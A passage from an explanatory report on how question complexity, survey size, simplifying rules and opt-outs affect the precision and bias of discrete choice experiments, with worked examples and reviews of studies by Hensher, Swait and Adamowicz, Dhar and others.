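ratio = |U(x) − U(y)| / Σₖ |βₖ(xₖ − yₖ)|

The denominator adds up the utility differences on every attribute without letting advantages cancel disadvantages. If one option is at least as good on every attribute, nothing cancels and the ratio is 1, its maximum. If the advantages and disadvantages balance exactly, the ratio is 0. In their model, a person receives a noisy signal about which option is better, and the signal becomes more precise as the ratio rises. The ratio often conflicts with entropy when applied to the laptop bag, with Hauser's part-worths and a scale of 1.

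| Choice between two bags | Utility gap | Entropy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same features, one is $1 cheaper | 0.2 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| One has a handle and costs $9 more | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Same price, one has a pocket | 1.0 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| One has a handle and a pocket and costs $25 more | 2.0 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

The first two questions have the same utility gap, so the logit model predicts a 55/45 split and the same entropy for both. The ratio model predicts that nearly everyone will take the cheaper of two identical bags and that the handle question will split close to 50/50.

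The best test of this idea uses choices with a known right answer, which rules out differences in taste. In *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, Enke and Shubatt (2023) paid people a bonus for picking the lottery with the higher expected value in 2,220 problems. They measured dissimilarity by lining up the outcomes of the two lotteries from worst to best and averaging the differences. The following pairs of lotteries, taken from Shubatt and Yang, illustrate the measure. In each pair, the first option is worth $9 on average and the second is worth $6.56.

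| First option | Second option | Gap in expected value | Dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of $27, otherwise $3 | 20% chance of $20, otherwise $3.20 | $2.44 | $2.74 |
| $9 for certain | 20% chance of $20, otherwise $3.20 | $2.44 | $6.84 |

The gap is the same in both comparisons, but the second requires people to weigh a sure sum against a chance of more. The amount by which dissimilarity exceeds the gap was by far the most important predictor of mistakes. Enke and Shubatt combined this measure with other features into an index and applied the index to a million decisions about ordinary lotteries. The index explained 1.8 to 12.4 times as much of the variation in inconsistency and other signs of error as closeness in utility. Letting the noise in a logit model depend on the index improved the fit by 14%, more than all the components of prospect theory, the leading psychological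 model of risky choice, combined.

Shubatt and Yang tested their ratio on lotteries, delayed payments and goods with several attributes whose values the experimenters had assigned. For these goods, error rates and inconsistent answers were more than four times as common at the lowest ratios as at the highest. Some of that difference would appear even if error variance were constant, because the ratio includes the utility gap. The measure explained 70% of the predictable variation in choices among the goods and over 90% in the other two domains. For the goods, however, some of the fit comes from the new model being more flexible than the leading existing one.

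People's choices may be noisy in different ways. Mezzadri and Woodford studied choices that did not involve personal preferences and found one group whose noise depended on the values of the options and another whose answers depended more on how they distorted the differences between attributes. *Testing Models of Complexity Aversion* (Georgalos and Nabil, 2025) studies lottery choices, where complexity means more outcomes, and finds that a set of simple rules best predicted most people's answers. Some apparent noise may therefore come from people switching methods.

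With three or more alternatives, hard comparisons can bias choices as well as make them noisier. Suppose a survey offers a bag with a handle and two plain bags that differ only in price. Respondents may be unsure how the handle bag compares with either plain one, but they can easily see that the cheaper plain bag is better than the other. In Shubatt and Yang's model, this easy comparison raises their opinion of the cheaper plain bag relative to the handle bag. Changing the scale in the logit formula cannot reproduce this effect, because an extra option would still take share from the others in proportion to their existing shares.

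The ratio also casts doubt on the calculation of statistical efficiency. Suppose travellers value time at 1.5 pence a minute, and one route is ten minutes faster but costs 20 pence more. The cheaper route is better by 5 pence, and the time and cost differences add up to 35 pence, so the ratio is 0.14. If the faster route instead saves 20 minutes and costs 40 pence more, both amounts double and the ratio stays the same. The logit model predicts that a larger share of people will choose the cheaper route in the second question, so larger differences add information, but under the ratio model the split is the same in both questions and they are equally informative.

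The yogurt survey gives a rough indication of which is closer to the truth. Calculated with Conlon and colleagues' average part-worths, the wider levels increased the total difference between two yogurts by about 60%. Scale fell by 21%. It would have fallen by 38% if it were inversely proportional to dissimilarity, and would not have changed if it were constant.

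## Effects of the numbers of attributes, alternatives, levels and choice sets

A survey can also become harder as it grows in any of five dimensions: the number of attributes, the number of levels per attribute, the range of those levels, the number of alternatives in a choice set, and the number of choice sets each person answers. If a bigger survey lowers the scale λ, it needs more respondents to reach the same precision. When the alternatives are close in utility, the t statistic of a part-worth is proportional to λ, so the required sample is proportional to 1/λ². Lowering the scale by 10% therefore requires 23% more respondents, and lowering it by 30% requires about twice as many.

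### Varying the survey itself

Studies that vary one design dimension at a time, such as the number of alternatives, are hard to compare because they also differ in product, country and respondents. Hensher (2003), in *Revealing Differences in Willingness to Pay*, noted that no study had systematically varied all the main dimensions, and proposed a "design of designs", an experiment whose attributes are the dimensions of the survey.

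Hensher tried this on people who drove to work in Sydney. They chose between versions of their commute that differed in travel time, in how much that time varied and in cost, with levels based on a recent trip of their own. Hensher's plan used these values:

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Choice sets per person | 6, 9, 12 or 15 |
| Alternatives, besides the recent trip | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Attributes | 3, 4, 5 or 6 |
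| Levels per attribute | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Range of levels | narrow, medium or wide |

These values allow 432 combinations. Hensher used 16 of them and assigned each commuter to one at random. The smallest survey had six questions, each comparing two trips on three attributes, for a total of 36 attribute values. The largest had 15 questions, each comparing four trips on six attributes, for a total of 360.

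Hensher varied the number of attributes by splitting and merging them, which kept the subject the same. The three-attribute surveys showed total time, variability and total cost. The six-attribute surveys divided total time into free-flow, slowed-down and stop-start time, and total cost into tolls and running costs.

Sixteen surveys are enough to estimate an effect for each dimension, but too few to show how the dimensions interact, for instance whether extra attributes do more harm when there are four alternatives. The plan also doesn't fully separate the dimensions, since its surveys with two alternatives average 3.8 attributes and those with three or four alternatives average 4.9.

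Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, used the same survey instrument in Chile and let the scale depend on the survey's dimensions. A scale function of this kind could be

λ = exp(θ₁A + θ₂J + θ₃J² + θ₄T + θ₅T² + …)

where A is the number of attributes, J the number of alternatives and T the number of choice sets. This approach avoids the circularity of the entropy models, because the researcher knows A, J and T before anyone answers.

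Caussade and colleagues found that all five dimensions affected the error variance, but they found no systematic effect on willingness to pay. Contu's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Choice Modeling* (2013), reviews research on complexity and ranks the effects of these dimensions. The number of attributes mattered most, followed by the number of alternatives, and the number of choice sets mattered least. As the number of alternatives increased, the scale rose and then fell.

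Later studies partly agree. Meyerhoff, Oehlmann and Weller (2015), in *The Influence of Design Dimensions on Stated Choices in an Environmental Context*, also found that every dimension affected the error variance. Chintakayala, Hess and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of Stated Choice Design Dimensions on Model Estimates*, repeated Hensher's approach in Britain and found smaller effects than expected. Some of their more complex surveys even had a higher scale. This need not contradict the Chilean result, because a curve that rises before it falls means a somewhat larger survey can produce more consistent answers.

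### Attributes

Adding an attribute lets the researcher estimate its part-worth, and in theory has little effect on the precision of the other estimates. With eight pairs of bags that differ in every feature, the researcher can estimate the part-worths of seven two-level features as precisely as those of three, provided that the part-worths are small and people answer equally well in both cases.

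People probably answer less consistently as the number of attributes grows. Contu reports that error variance rose with the number of attributes in DeShazo and Fermo's study, which used seven to nine, in the Chilean study, and in several experiments that varied fewer design dimensions. *The Dimensionality of a Choice Experiment* (2021), part of a guide for environmental economists, instead interprets the studies by Caussade and colleagues and by Meyerhoff and colleagues as evidence that more attributes do no harm. Both studies report that the number of attributes changed the error variance, so this interpretation can be right only if people became more consistent as the number grew, which the other experiments make unlikely.

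The guide also notes that both studies added attributes by splitting existing ones, as Hensher did. Meyerhoff and colleagues, for example, divided biodiversity into biodiversity in forests and in the rest of the landscape. A commuter who adds free-flow and congested time back together does more arithmetic but learns nothing new about the trip. An attribute that introduces a new subject could be harder to weigh, so these studies may underestimate how much a long list of attributes burdens respondents.

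A short list of attributes can also bias estimates, because it may omit something that matters to people. Suppose a survey about laptop bags does not mention sturdiness, and respondents assume that a $100 bag is sturdier than a $75 one. If they value the sturdiness they imagine at 1.5 units, the $25 price cut appears to be worth 3.5 units instead of 5, and the estimated value of a handle rises from $10 to $14.29. Correcting for scale would not remove this error, which could occur even if respondents answered with perfect consistency.

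Chintakayala and colleagues cite this worry as a reason not to oversimplify surveys. Hensher, Rose and Puckett (2007), in *Selective developments in choice analysis*, go further, arguing that the relevance of the information matters more than its amount and that much of the fear of cognitive burden is unfounded. This argument is convincing for attributes that drive the decision, but it does not justify splitting one attribute into three. *Modeling the Effects of Including/Excluding Attributes in Choice Experiments* (2007) studies the question directly by varying which attributes respondents see. Researchers who need many attributes can use partial profiles, which vary only some of the attributes in each question.

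### Alternatives

A choice among four bags provides less than three times the Fisher information of a choice between two, although it gives three of Hauser's inequalities instead of one. For example, the eight possible bags with or without a handle, a pocket and the low price can form two groups of four, with each feature on two bags in each group. Four questions, two about each group, can then replace the four pairs in the earlier survey.

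| Survey | D-error, part-worths of zero | D-error, Hauser's part-worths |
|---|---|---|
| Four questions with two bags each | 1.00 | 22.8 |
| Four questions with four bags each | 1.00 | 5.8 |

If people care about none of the features, the extra bags add nothing. If they have strong preferences, sets of four are much better than pairs, because they are more likely to contain a bag that is nearly as attractive as the favourite. The researcher gets this benefit without guessing any part-worths. Someone with a good prior could get most of it from pairs, since changing two entries in the earlier survey reduced its D-error to 7.0. Extra alternatives can therefore partly replace prior knowledge, but respondents have to read twice as many bags.

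Most studies find that consistency rises and then falls as alternatives are added, but they disagree about where it peaks. Contu reports that DeShazo and Fermo found the lowest error variance with three alternatives, and that Arentze and colleagues found no significant difference between two and three. Chung, Boyer and Han (2011), in *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, recommend five. Contu says they varied the number from three to twelve and included a no-choice option, so the five options are probably four products and "none".

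The initial rise may occur because people choose more easily when at least one option suits them. Someone who dislikes both bags in a pair has little reason to care which one they pick. Beyond a few alternatives, the work of comparing them presumably outweighs this advantage. Adding alternatives may also have a drawback that the scale doesn't capture. *The Dimensionality of a Choice Experiment* describes a study in which people who saw four or five alternatives besides the status quo seemed more likely to treat a high cost as a sign of quality. This would distort the price part-worth in the same way as the imagined sturdiness of the $100 bag.

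The guide also recommends that researchers with a large enough sample give one group only two alternatives and use its answers as a benchmark for the rest. In theory, a single choice between two alternatives gives people no incentive to misstate their preferences, while a choice among three or more can.

### Levels and their range

With two price levels, $75 and $100, every pair of bags with different prices has a $25 gap. With four levels evenly spaced over the same range, the average gap falls to about $14. If the effect of price is linear and the choices stay close to 50/50, each answer then provides 37% as much information about that effect as it would with two levels. But four levels let the researcher test whether the effect is linear, for instance by checking whether a price cut from $100 to $92 matters as much as one from $83 to $75.

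A wider range has the opposite effect, up to the point where choices become too predictable. In the yogurt survey, wider levels increased the total difference between two yogurts by about 60% and lowered the scale by 21%. If the choices had remained close to even, the information would have increased by a factor of about 1.6 (1.6² × 0.79²), so the wider levels would still have been worth using.

*The Dimensionality of a Choice Experiment* reports that in both the Chilean and the environmental study, people answered more consistently when attributes had more levels and when the range was narrow. These may be partly the same effect, because adding levels within a fixed range also shrinks the typical difference between two alternatives. But the gain in consistency would have to be large to make up for the information lost by adding levels. In the price example, the scale would have to rise by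 64% to offset the loss from moving from two levels to four.

### Choice sets, learning and fatigue

Asking each person more questions is usually cheaper than finding more people, but it is a weaker substitute than the D-error suggests. The ordinary logit model treats twelve answers from one person like single answers from twelve people. If tastes differ, however, extra answers from the same person say more about that person and little about everyone else. Suppose the handle's part-worth varies between people with a standard deviation of σ, and every question about it splits people roughly evenly, so that one answer has a variance of 4. With N people answering T questions each, the variance of the estimated average part-worth is approximately

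σ²/N + 4/(NT)

More questions shrink only the second term. The table shows how many respondents the researcher needs for a standard error of 0.1.

| Choice sets per person | Respondents, identical tastes | Respondents, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 67 | 167 |
| 12 | 34 | 134 |
| 24 | 17 | 117 |

Doubling the survey from six questions to twelve halves the required sample if everyone has the same tastes, but cuts it by only about 20% if tastes vary this much. Long surveys are more useful when the researcher wants to estimate each person's willingness to pay, because each estimate depends heavily on that person's own answers.

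People may become more consistent as they learn the task and less consistent as they tire. To measure these effects, researchers must separate a question's position from its content, because a late question may also be an easy one. Contu describes two ways to do this: repeating the questions and randomizing their order. Arentze and colleagues gave people the same eight questions twice and found no fatigue. Carlsson and colleagues made the same comparison but allowed tastes to vary, and they found learning. Respondents may have noticed the repetition, however. Czajkowski and colleagues put 26 questions in random order and also found learning, but consistency became significantly higher than at the start only after the tenth question.

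Other evidence points to fatigue. Contu reports that Bradley and Daly found it from the fifth question on and Hu from the sixth. In the Chilean study, the fitted curve implies that learning prevails until about the tenth choice set. Hess and colleagues found no consistent pattern across five surveys from different countries, though they saw more learning than fatigue. Several other studies found no effect.

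The effects also tend to be small when they do appear. Bech, Kjaer and Lauridsen (2011), in *Does the number of choice sets matter?*, gave 1,053 people 5, 9 or 17 choice sets. Contu reports that the error variance was only slightly higher with 17 than with 5. Studies more consistently find that people speed up, which could reflect learning or a wish to be done with the survey.

Chung and colleagues found that six choice sets were optimal for consistency, but mild fatigue is a poor reason to stop there, because a longer survey can give more precise estimates even after consistency starts to fall. If doubling a survey's length lowers the scale in the second half to 80% of the original, the longer survey still gives about 1.6 times as much information, assuming similar tastes and closely matched alternatives. Even an analyst who treats early and late answers alike would do better to keep the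 second half unless its scale fell below about 41% of the original.

A stronger reason is that some people stop answering. In the environmental study by Meyerhoff and colleagues, the chance of dropping out rose with the number of choice sets and attributes, was higher with five alternatives, and depended on people's social and demographic characteristics. A long survey can therefore change who is in the sample, and extra answers from those who remain will not correct this.

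### When willingness to pay changes

A lower scale across a whole survey does not bias willingness to pay, so a bigger survey affects the conclusions more if it changes the ratios between part-worths. Hensher and colleagues contrast two accounts of how people cope with complexity. In one, people consider every attribute but make more errors, which lowers only the scale. In the other, they ration their attention and skip some attributes. Skipping can push willingness to pay in either direction. If a fifth of respondents ignored the handle, its average value would fall from $10 to roughly $8, whereas if a fifth ignored the price, the estimate would rise to about $12.50.

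Two analyses of the Sydney data produced conflicting results. Hensher (2004), in *Identifying the Influence of Stated Choice Design Dimensionality on Willingness to Pay*, let the part-worths depend on the survey's dimensions and found that people put a higher value on saving travel time in more complex surveys. The 2006 version of Hensher's *Revealing Differences in Willingness to Pay* compared the average values from the different surveys. The numbers of attributes and alternatives seemed to matter when Hensher looked at each dimension alone, but no systematic differences remained after he controlled for all of them. Surveys with more alternatives also tended to have more attributes, which may partly explain why the differences disappeared. With only 16 surveys, a test of all the dimensions together could also miss a real effect of moderate size.

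Rose, Hensher and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying differences in willingness-to-pay due to dimensionality in stated choice experiments*, combined data from Sydney, Santiago and Taichung. According to Contu, adding alternatives raised the estimated value of travel time in Australia and Taiwan but lowered it in Chile, while the number of choice sets affected it only in Chile. Adding attributes generally lowered the estimate. A bias that is positive in some countries and negative in others is difficult to correct, and averaging over several countries could hide it. Chung and colleagues also report that the numbers of alternatives and choice sets can affect willingness to pay.

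In contrast to these results, the Chilean study found no systematic effect, and in the environmental study Meyerhoff and colleagues found that willingness to pay did not change significantly when they allowed the error variance to depend on the survey's dimensions. The latter finding is reassuring about the correction for scale, but it comes from comparing two models of the same answers, so it does not establish that people who saw larger surveys expressed the same values as people who saw smaller ones.

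The size of the design can also affect how often people choose the status quo. Oehlmann, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2017), in *Uncovering context-induced status quo effects in choice experiments*, found that people chose it less often when each choice set had more alternatives, and more often when they faced more choice sets or a wider range of levels. A single change in scale for the whole survey cannot explain shifts in both directions.

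Each respondent in these experiments saw the same number of attributes and alternatives in every question, so any effect of those numbers on the scale applied to all of that person's questions. The experiments therefore do not test the bias that most concerns designers of utility-balanced surveys, which arises when the scale differs between questions in the same survey.

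## Simplifying rules and opt-outs when choices are hard

Respondents can also cope with a hard question by changing how they decide. Someone who finds a choice set tiring may compare only the prices, or tick "none of these" to finish sooner. Skipping attributes can bias estimates of willingness to pay, whereas a general increase in noise does not.

The earlier pair of questions about a handle worth $10 shows how large the error can be. In the hard question, where the handle costs $12.50 extra, 62% of people take the plain bag. Suppose everyone still weighs up the easy question, but a fifth of respondents answer the hard one by taking the cheaper bag. The share choosing the plain bag rises to 70%, and an analyst who assumes that everyone weighs up both questions would value the handle at $7.66. If the same fifth instead took the bag with the handle in the hard question, the estimate would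 be $12.53. A larger sample would not correct either error.

### One question answered by four rules

Suppose a buyer's laptop bag has worn out and a survey offers four replacements, including the model they already own. The utilities are calculated from Hauser's part-worths, relative to a plain $100 bag.

| Bag | Features | Price | Utility | Rule that leads to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | handle and pocket | $100 | 3 | ignore the price |
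| B | handle | $80 | 6 | full trade-off |
| C | neither | $75 | 5 | decide on price alone |
| D (current model) | pocket | $90 | 3 | take the familiar option |

A buyer who makes the full trade-off adds up the value of every attribute and takes Bag B. Psychologists call this rule compensatory, because a low price can compensate for a missing pocket. A buyer who decides on price alone takes Bag C, and would look at the features only to break a tie. Ignoring one or more attributes is called attribute non-attendance. A buyer who ignores the price takes Bag A. A buyer who ignores only the handle takes Bag C, just like the buyer who decides on price alone, so one answer seldom reveals which rule a person used.

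Taking Bag D requires no comparison. In *Integrating routine, variety seeking and compensatory choice in a utility maximizing framework*, Adamowicz and Swait (2010) suggest that shoppers often repeat a past choice to save effort, particularly with cheap supermarket goods.

Adding noise to the model cannot reproduce the effect of these rules. At a scale of 1, the logit model predicts that 68% of buyers take Bag B and 25% take Bag C. Halving the scale, which adds noise, changes the shares to 49% and 30%, but Bag B still leads. If half the buyers decide on price alone, however, Bag C leads with 63%.

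Difficulty may not be the only reason people simplify. In an eye-tracking study that Swait and Adamowicz review, Russo and Dosher found that people choosing between two options sometimes ignored minor attributes, or counted how many attributes favoured each option without considering by how much. These shortcuts did not seem to depend on how hard the decision was, so they may have been habits.

### Swait and Adamowicz's model of strategy switching

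*The Influence of Task Complexity on Consumer Choice* (Swait and Adamowicz, 2001) uses a model in which the decision rule can change from question to question. The model and estimates discussed here come from their 1997 working paper, *Choice Task Complexity and Decision Strategy Selection*.

The model assumes that a respondent answers each question in one of several hidden states, or latent classes. Each state has its own part-worths and its own logit formula. If every part-worth in a state is zero except those for brand, a person in that state chooses by brand. Which state a person is in depends on an unobserved quantity Y:

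Y = α₁H + α₂H² + α₃C + α₄C² + α₅HC + ν

H is the entropy of the current question, C is the total entropy of the questions already answered, and ν is a random error. Cut-off points divide the range of Y into one interval per state. The probability of choosing an option is the average of its probabilities in each state, weighted by the probability of being in that state. Swait and Adamowicz calculated entropy using equal attribute weights, so the model avoids the circularity of their 1999 scale model.

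They applied it to 3,942 choices by 280 grocery shoppers, who each saw 16 sets of frozen orange juices that differed in brand, grade, sweetness, pack size and price. Every set included a low-grade sweetened juice at $1.00, and some sets also let shoppers buy nothing. A model with three states fitted better than models with one, two or four, after a penalty for extra parameters.

Swait and Adamowicz interpret one state as full trade-off because people in it respond to many attributes of every brand. In another, choices depend mainly on brand and sweetness. In the remaining state, only the attributes of the generic juice and the pack size of one brand, Minute Maid, have significant effects. Willingness to pay differs greatly between states. The coefficients for Minute Maid imply that people would pay about 5 cents more for unsweetened juice in the full trade-off state and about $1.71 more in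 the brand-and-sweetness state, which is more than the juice costs.

The table gives the probability of the two main states, calculated from the reported coefficients. The third state stays at 16–18% throughout.

| Stage of survey | Entropy of question | Full trade-off | Mostly brand and sweetness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 57% | 27% |
| Start | 1.0 | 43% | 39% |
| Halfway (C = 8) | 0.6 | 42% | 41% |
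| Halfway (C = 8) | 1.0 | 29% | 55% |
| End (C = 15) | 1.0 | 46% | 37% |

Swait and Adamowicz conclude that people switch from making the full trade-off to using simpler rules as questions get harder and as the survey goes on. The coefficients support the effect of survey progress only for the first half of the survey, because the effect of cumulative entropy peaks when cumulative entropy is about 7 and disappears by the end. The conclusion about harder questions also doesn't hold below an entropy of about 0.6, where added difficulty makes the full trade-off more likely.

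More seriously, the paper's formula and its discussion of the results imply opposite directions for the effect. The table follows the discussion. The printed formula puts the states in the opposite order, so the same coefficients would mean that people move towards the full trade-off as entropy rises above 0.6. Either the formula or the discussion must contain a sign error.

Calling a state a "rule" also takes some interpretation. Swait and Adamowicz treat attributes without a significant effect as ones that people ignored, but some of those coefficients are very imprecise. In the third state, the sweetness of one brand has a coefficient of −11 and a t statistic of 0.0, which is no evidence that anyone ignored it. Their model also treats a person's 16 answers as unrelated, so it cannot distinguish a shopper who switches to judging by sweetness from one who always hated sweetened juice. The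 significant coefficients on entropy are some evidence for switching, because fixed tastes should not vary with the question.

### Declining to choose

Tversky and Shafir (1992) argued in *Choice under Conflict* that people are more likely to put off a decision when they feel conflicted about the options. They found that adding options or improving them could make people more likely to defer, look for something else or take the default.

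The logit model cannot produce this result. Suppose a survey offers one bag with a utility of 5, and opting out has a utility of 4. The model predicts that 27% of people will opt out. If the survey adds a second bag with the same utility, the prediction falls to 16%, because some people who rejected the first bag will like the second.

Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, tested the effect of closeness directly. Students imagined shopping for products such as speakers and laptops. Each saw one attractive product, two equally attractive products, or an attractive product and an inferior one, and could always decline to choose. In the second experiment, everyone first saw the same list of five products, so that they could not infer from the choice set what else was on the market. The table gives the share who declined, averaged over four product categories.

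| Experiment | One product | Two equally attractive products | One attractive, one inferior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (190 students) | 41% | 52% | 28% |
| 2 (300 students) | 36% | 47% | 18% |

In the first experiment, the results depended on how close the two attractive products were in overall appeal, and hardly at all on whether they differed on two attributes or four. A utility-balanced design changes how close the products are in overall appeal.

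Close questions can still be worth asking despite these results. In the second experiment, 53% of people chose between the two attractive products, and they split roughly evenly. When one product was inferior, 82% chose, but about 91% of them took the better one. For the same attribute differences, the close pair still gives about twice as much information per respondent, even if the refusals provide none. The greater danger is that the people who decline differ from those who choose.

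*A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (2022) also casts doubt on whether conflict between options reliably makes people defer a choice. It reports 40 replications of this line of research, including variations on the original designs, with 26,703 participants in total. Because these experiments are so much larger than Dhar's, they should count for more.

### The status quo in environmental surveys

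Boxall, Adamowicz and Moon (2009), in *Complexity in choice experiments*, reanalysed two Canadian surveys in which people chose between the current situation and two alternatives. In Alberta, 519 people answered up to eight questions about caribou, and in Saskatchewan, 192 people answered up to 16 about forest management. Boxall and colleagues measured complexity by counting the attributes on which one of the three options differed from the other two, and those on which all three differed. They also recorded each question's position in the survey.

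All three measures made people more likely to choose the status quo in both provinces. Each extra attribute on which a single alternative differed multiplied the odds of choosing the status quo by about 1.3 in Alberta and 1.2 in Saskatchewan. From the first question to the last, those odds rose by a factor of 2.3 in Alberta and 1.4 in Saskatchewan. Older people also chose the status quo more often.

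This complicates valuation. The model includes a constant for the status quo, which represents the utility people attach to it beyond its listed attributes. To estimate what a household would pay for a programme that helps caribou, the analyst has to decide how much of that constant reflects a real preference. The table gives the results in dollars per household per year.

| Treatment of the status quo constant | Alberta | Saskatchewan |
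|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | $94 | $119 |
| Include all of it | −$301 | −$132 |
| Include it, with all complexity effects set to zero | $260 | $102 |
| Include it, with the complexity of one changed attribute and one question | $147 | $63 |
| Include it, with the programme's actual number of changes and one question | −$15 | −$52 |

The same answers can therefore imply that Albertans would pay $260 for the programme or that they would want $301 in compensation. The estimates in the last three rows are also imprecise, and only the $260 is more than twice its standard error. Boxall and colleagues do not claim to know which treatment is right, since a real referendum is also somewhat complex.

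Their evidence on complexity is limited because the original surveys were not experiments on complexity and always put the status quo first on the page. Some people may have chosen the status quo to protest against forest policy. Noise could also explain the result if the status quo started with less than a third of the choices, because more noise pushes the share of each of the three options towards a third. Boxall and colleagues tried to let the error variance change as well, but had trouble getting the model to converge.

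### Opting out at a cost

Mistaken opt-outs are easier to identify when the options pay money. Carvalho and Silverman (2019), in *Complexity and Sophistication*, randomly assigned 700 members of a US internet panel to simple or complex investment problems. Each person faced 25 problems and received the payoff from one. In the simple version, participants divided money between two assets whose payoffs depended on a coin toss. The complex version added three assets that were mixtures of the first two, so the possible payoffs were the same. A randomly chosen half could skip the investment and take a fixed sum between $2 and $20.

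Complexity alone lowered the expected return by $1.27, or about 4–5%. The share of portfolios that were worse than another available portfolio, regardless of the person's attitude to risk, rose from 28% to 37%. The option to skip lowered the average expected payoff by another $2.21 among people with complex problems, so it did not protect them from complexity.

Almost all of this loss fell on people with weak financial skills, which Carvalho and Silverman measured with tests of numeracy, financial literacy and consistency. The table gives their estimates for complex problems at the bottom and top of the skill scale.

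| | Lowest skill | Highest skill |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff, no option to skip | $24.11 | $28.99 |
| Expected payoff, with the option | $19.25 | $28.25 |
| Chance of skipping when investing could guarantee more | 38% | 5% |

A person who skips in the last row gets less money than they could have guaranteed by splitting the investment so that heads and tails paid the same.

### Why people opt out

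A respondent who opts out may prefer the status quo or not care which option they get. They may also be avoiding the effort of choosing, which may be sensible if the decision isn't worth it. Lanz and Provins (2015), in *Using discrete choice experiments to regulate the provision of water services*, raise this question about surveys that inform the prices of regulated utilities, where people choose the status quo so often that they may be refusing to consider the trade-offs at all.

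Real preferences cannot explain all of these results. Nobody who likes money prefers a smaller certain sum to a larger one, yet the least skilled investors often chose the smaller one. In the caribou survey, people's views on caribou probably did not change between the first question and the eighth, but how often they chose the status quo did. Indifference does not fit Dhar's results well either, because someone who is indifferent between two good products can pick either at random. Dhar distinguishes this from indecision, in which people cannot tell which option they prefer and hesitate to commit.

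Dhar's evidence also counts against the idea that people decline to choose simply out of laziness. In a third experiment, 30 students thought aloud while choosing. Those who declined to choose between two closely matched products expressed 5.2 thoughts on average, against 4.2 for those who chose, and their favourable thoughts were almost evenly divided between the two products. In a fourth, students who first rated how each feature affected their preference declined 17 percentage points more often than students who only read the descriptions. Rating the features made the same products seem closer in appeal. Medical Xpress (2016) describes a simpler mechanism proposed by Bhatia, in which people defer if they have not decided by a certain time. Close options could then produce more deferral because they take longer to tell apart, even if people have no wish to avoid them.

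Carvalho and Silverman favour the explanation that their investors opted out sensibly, to save effort. When nobody could opt out, 80% of the less skilled half typically spent under a minute on a problem, compared with 57% of the more skilled half. They then fitted a model in which gathering information takes attention and people opt out when the information isn't worth it. The estimated attention cost was 1.66 for the less skilled half and 0.76 for the rest, high enough to justify much of the money the less skilled gave up.

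But this estimate partly assumes its conclusion. In the model, the log odds of choosing one option over another depend on the difference in their values divided by the cost of attention. The inverse of that cost is therefore the scale of a logit model, and "higher attention costs" means only that people respond less to payoffs. People who misjudged how easy the problem was would look the same. The difference between the groups is also barely significant. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* gives a reason to doubt that people save attention so carefully. In its seven experiments, people deferred important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when deferral cost them money and brought no material benefit. They did not do this when one option was clearly dominant.

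A researcher estimating part-worths has less reason to care whether saving effort was sensible. Most surveys are hypothetical, so a respondent loses nothing by ticking the status quo, and either way the researcher learns little about the policy from the answer. The difference between saving effort and being unable to decide matters more when choosing a remedy. Payment that depends on the answers could change the behaviour of someone who is saving effort, but it would not help someone who cannot decide.

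### What analysts do about it

Analysts can correct for ignored attributes by asking respondents which ones they ignored and setting those part-worths to zero. They can also use the choices to infer which attributes were ignored, with a latent-class model like Swait and Adamowicz's, in which some classes have part-worths fixed at zero. With eight attributes there are 256 possible combinations of ignored attributes, so the analyst usually has to rule out most of them.

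Neither approach can easily distinguish an ignored attribute from an unimportant one. Suppose a quarter of buyers value a handle at $1 and the rest at $13, so the true average is $10. A model with one class that ignores handles and one that considers them will put about a quarter of people in the first class and estimate $13 for the second. If the analyst treats the first class's zeros as real values, the estimated average is $9.75, which is nearly right. If the analyst assumes that the first class values handles as much as the others do but took a shortcut, the estimate is $13. That assumption would be correct if those people had skipped the handle out of haste, but the analyst cannot tell from the choices alone whether they did.

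People may also ignore an attribute only because its levels hardly differ. A respondent who ignores price when the bags cost $75 and $80 may pay close attention to it when they cost $75 and $150. A price part-worth of zero estimated from a survey with the first pair of prices would therefore give bad forecasts for the second pair.

The usual correction for opt-outs is the constant that Boxall and colleagues used, often with a different value for each person. It lets the model match the share of people who opt out, but it combines a real preference for the status quo with every other reason for choosing it. Letting the constant depend on complexity separates some of these reasons, but requires the arbitrary decisions in the caribou table. A fixed constant also cannot explain why more people would opt out when a good option is added, if that effect is real.

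*Choosing not to choose*, a meta-analysis of environmental surveys, finds smaller status quo effects when analysts allow for differences between people, exclude protest answers or make the choices easier. Giving alternatives the same level of some attributes is one way to make choices easier. Excluding protesters is riskier, because a person who always chooses the status quo may be rejecting the survey or may not want to pay for any of the policies. Removing people who don't want to pay makes the estimated willingness to pay too high. Other researchers keep everyone who always chooses the status quo and add a separate equation for whether someone takes part in the trade-offs, but they still have to identify non-participants from the same repeated status quo answers.

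## Field tests of efficient designs against easier ones

Harder questions pay off only if they add more statistical efficiency than they cost in response efficiency. Both affect the number of respondents needed for a given precision, which for closely matched alternatives is roughly proportional to the D-error at constant scale divided by the square of the actual scale:

respondents needed ∝ D-error / λ²

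Zwerina, Huber and Kuhfeld's search, for example, lowered the D-error from 0.630 to 0.399. But the alternatives in the new design's questions are closer in utility, and if this lowers the scale from 1 to 0.8, the D-error rises to 0.399 / 0.64 = 0.623, almost as high as the old design's. The two designs break even when the scale falls by about 20%, which is equivalent to about 58% more error variance.

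The formula slightly overstates the damage, because a lower scale also moves the choice probabilities towards equality, which raises the p(1−p) part of the information. In the same example, as the scale approaches zero, the new design's D-error at constant scale approaches 0.365, its value for zero part-worths. Using 0.365 instead of 0.399 moves the break-even point to a 24% fall in scale, so the true figure is probably between 20% and 24%.

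If careless answering lowers scale by 20%, a question that splits people 50/50 loses 36% of its information, but one that splits them 92/8 loses only 6%. The lopsided question loses less because the lower scale also moves its split closer to 50/50, which offsets most of the loss.

A lower scale can also make a survey look better than it is to someone who compares only standard errors. The analyst estimates λβ, so a fall in scale shrinks both the estimated part-worths and their standard errors. In the original laptop bag question, which splits people 88/12, halving the scale halves the estimates but cuts their standard errors by only 27%. A fair trial has to compare t statistics, or the precision of ratios such as willingness to pay.

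### What the 44 experiments measured

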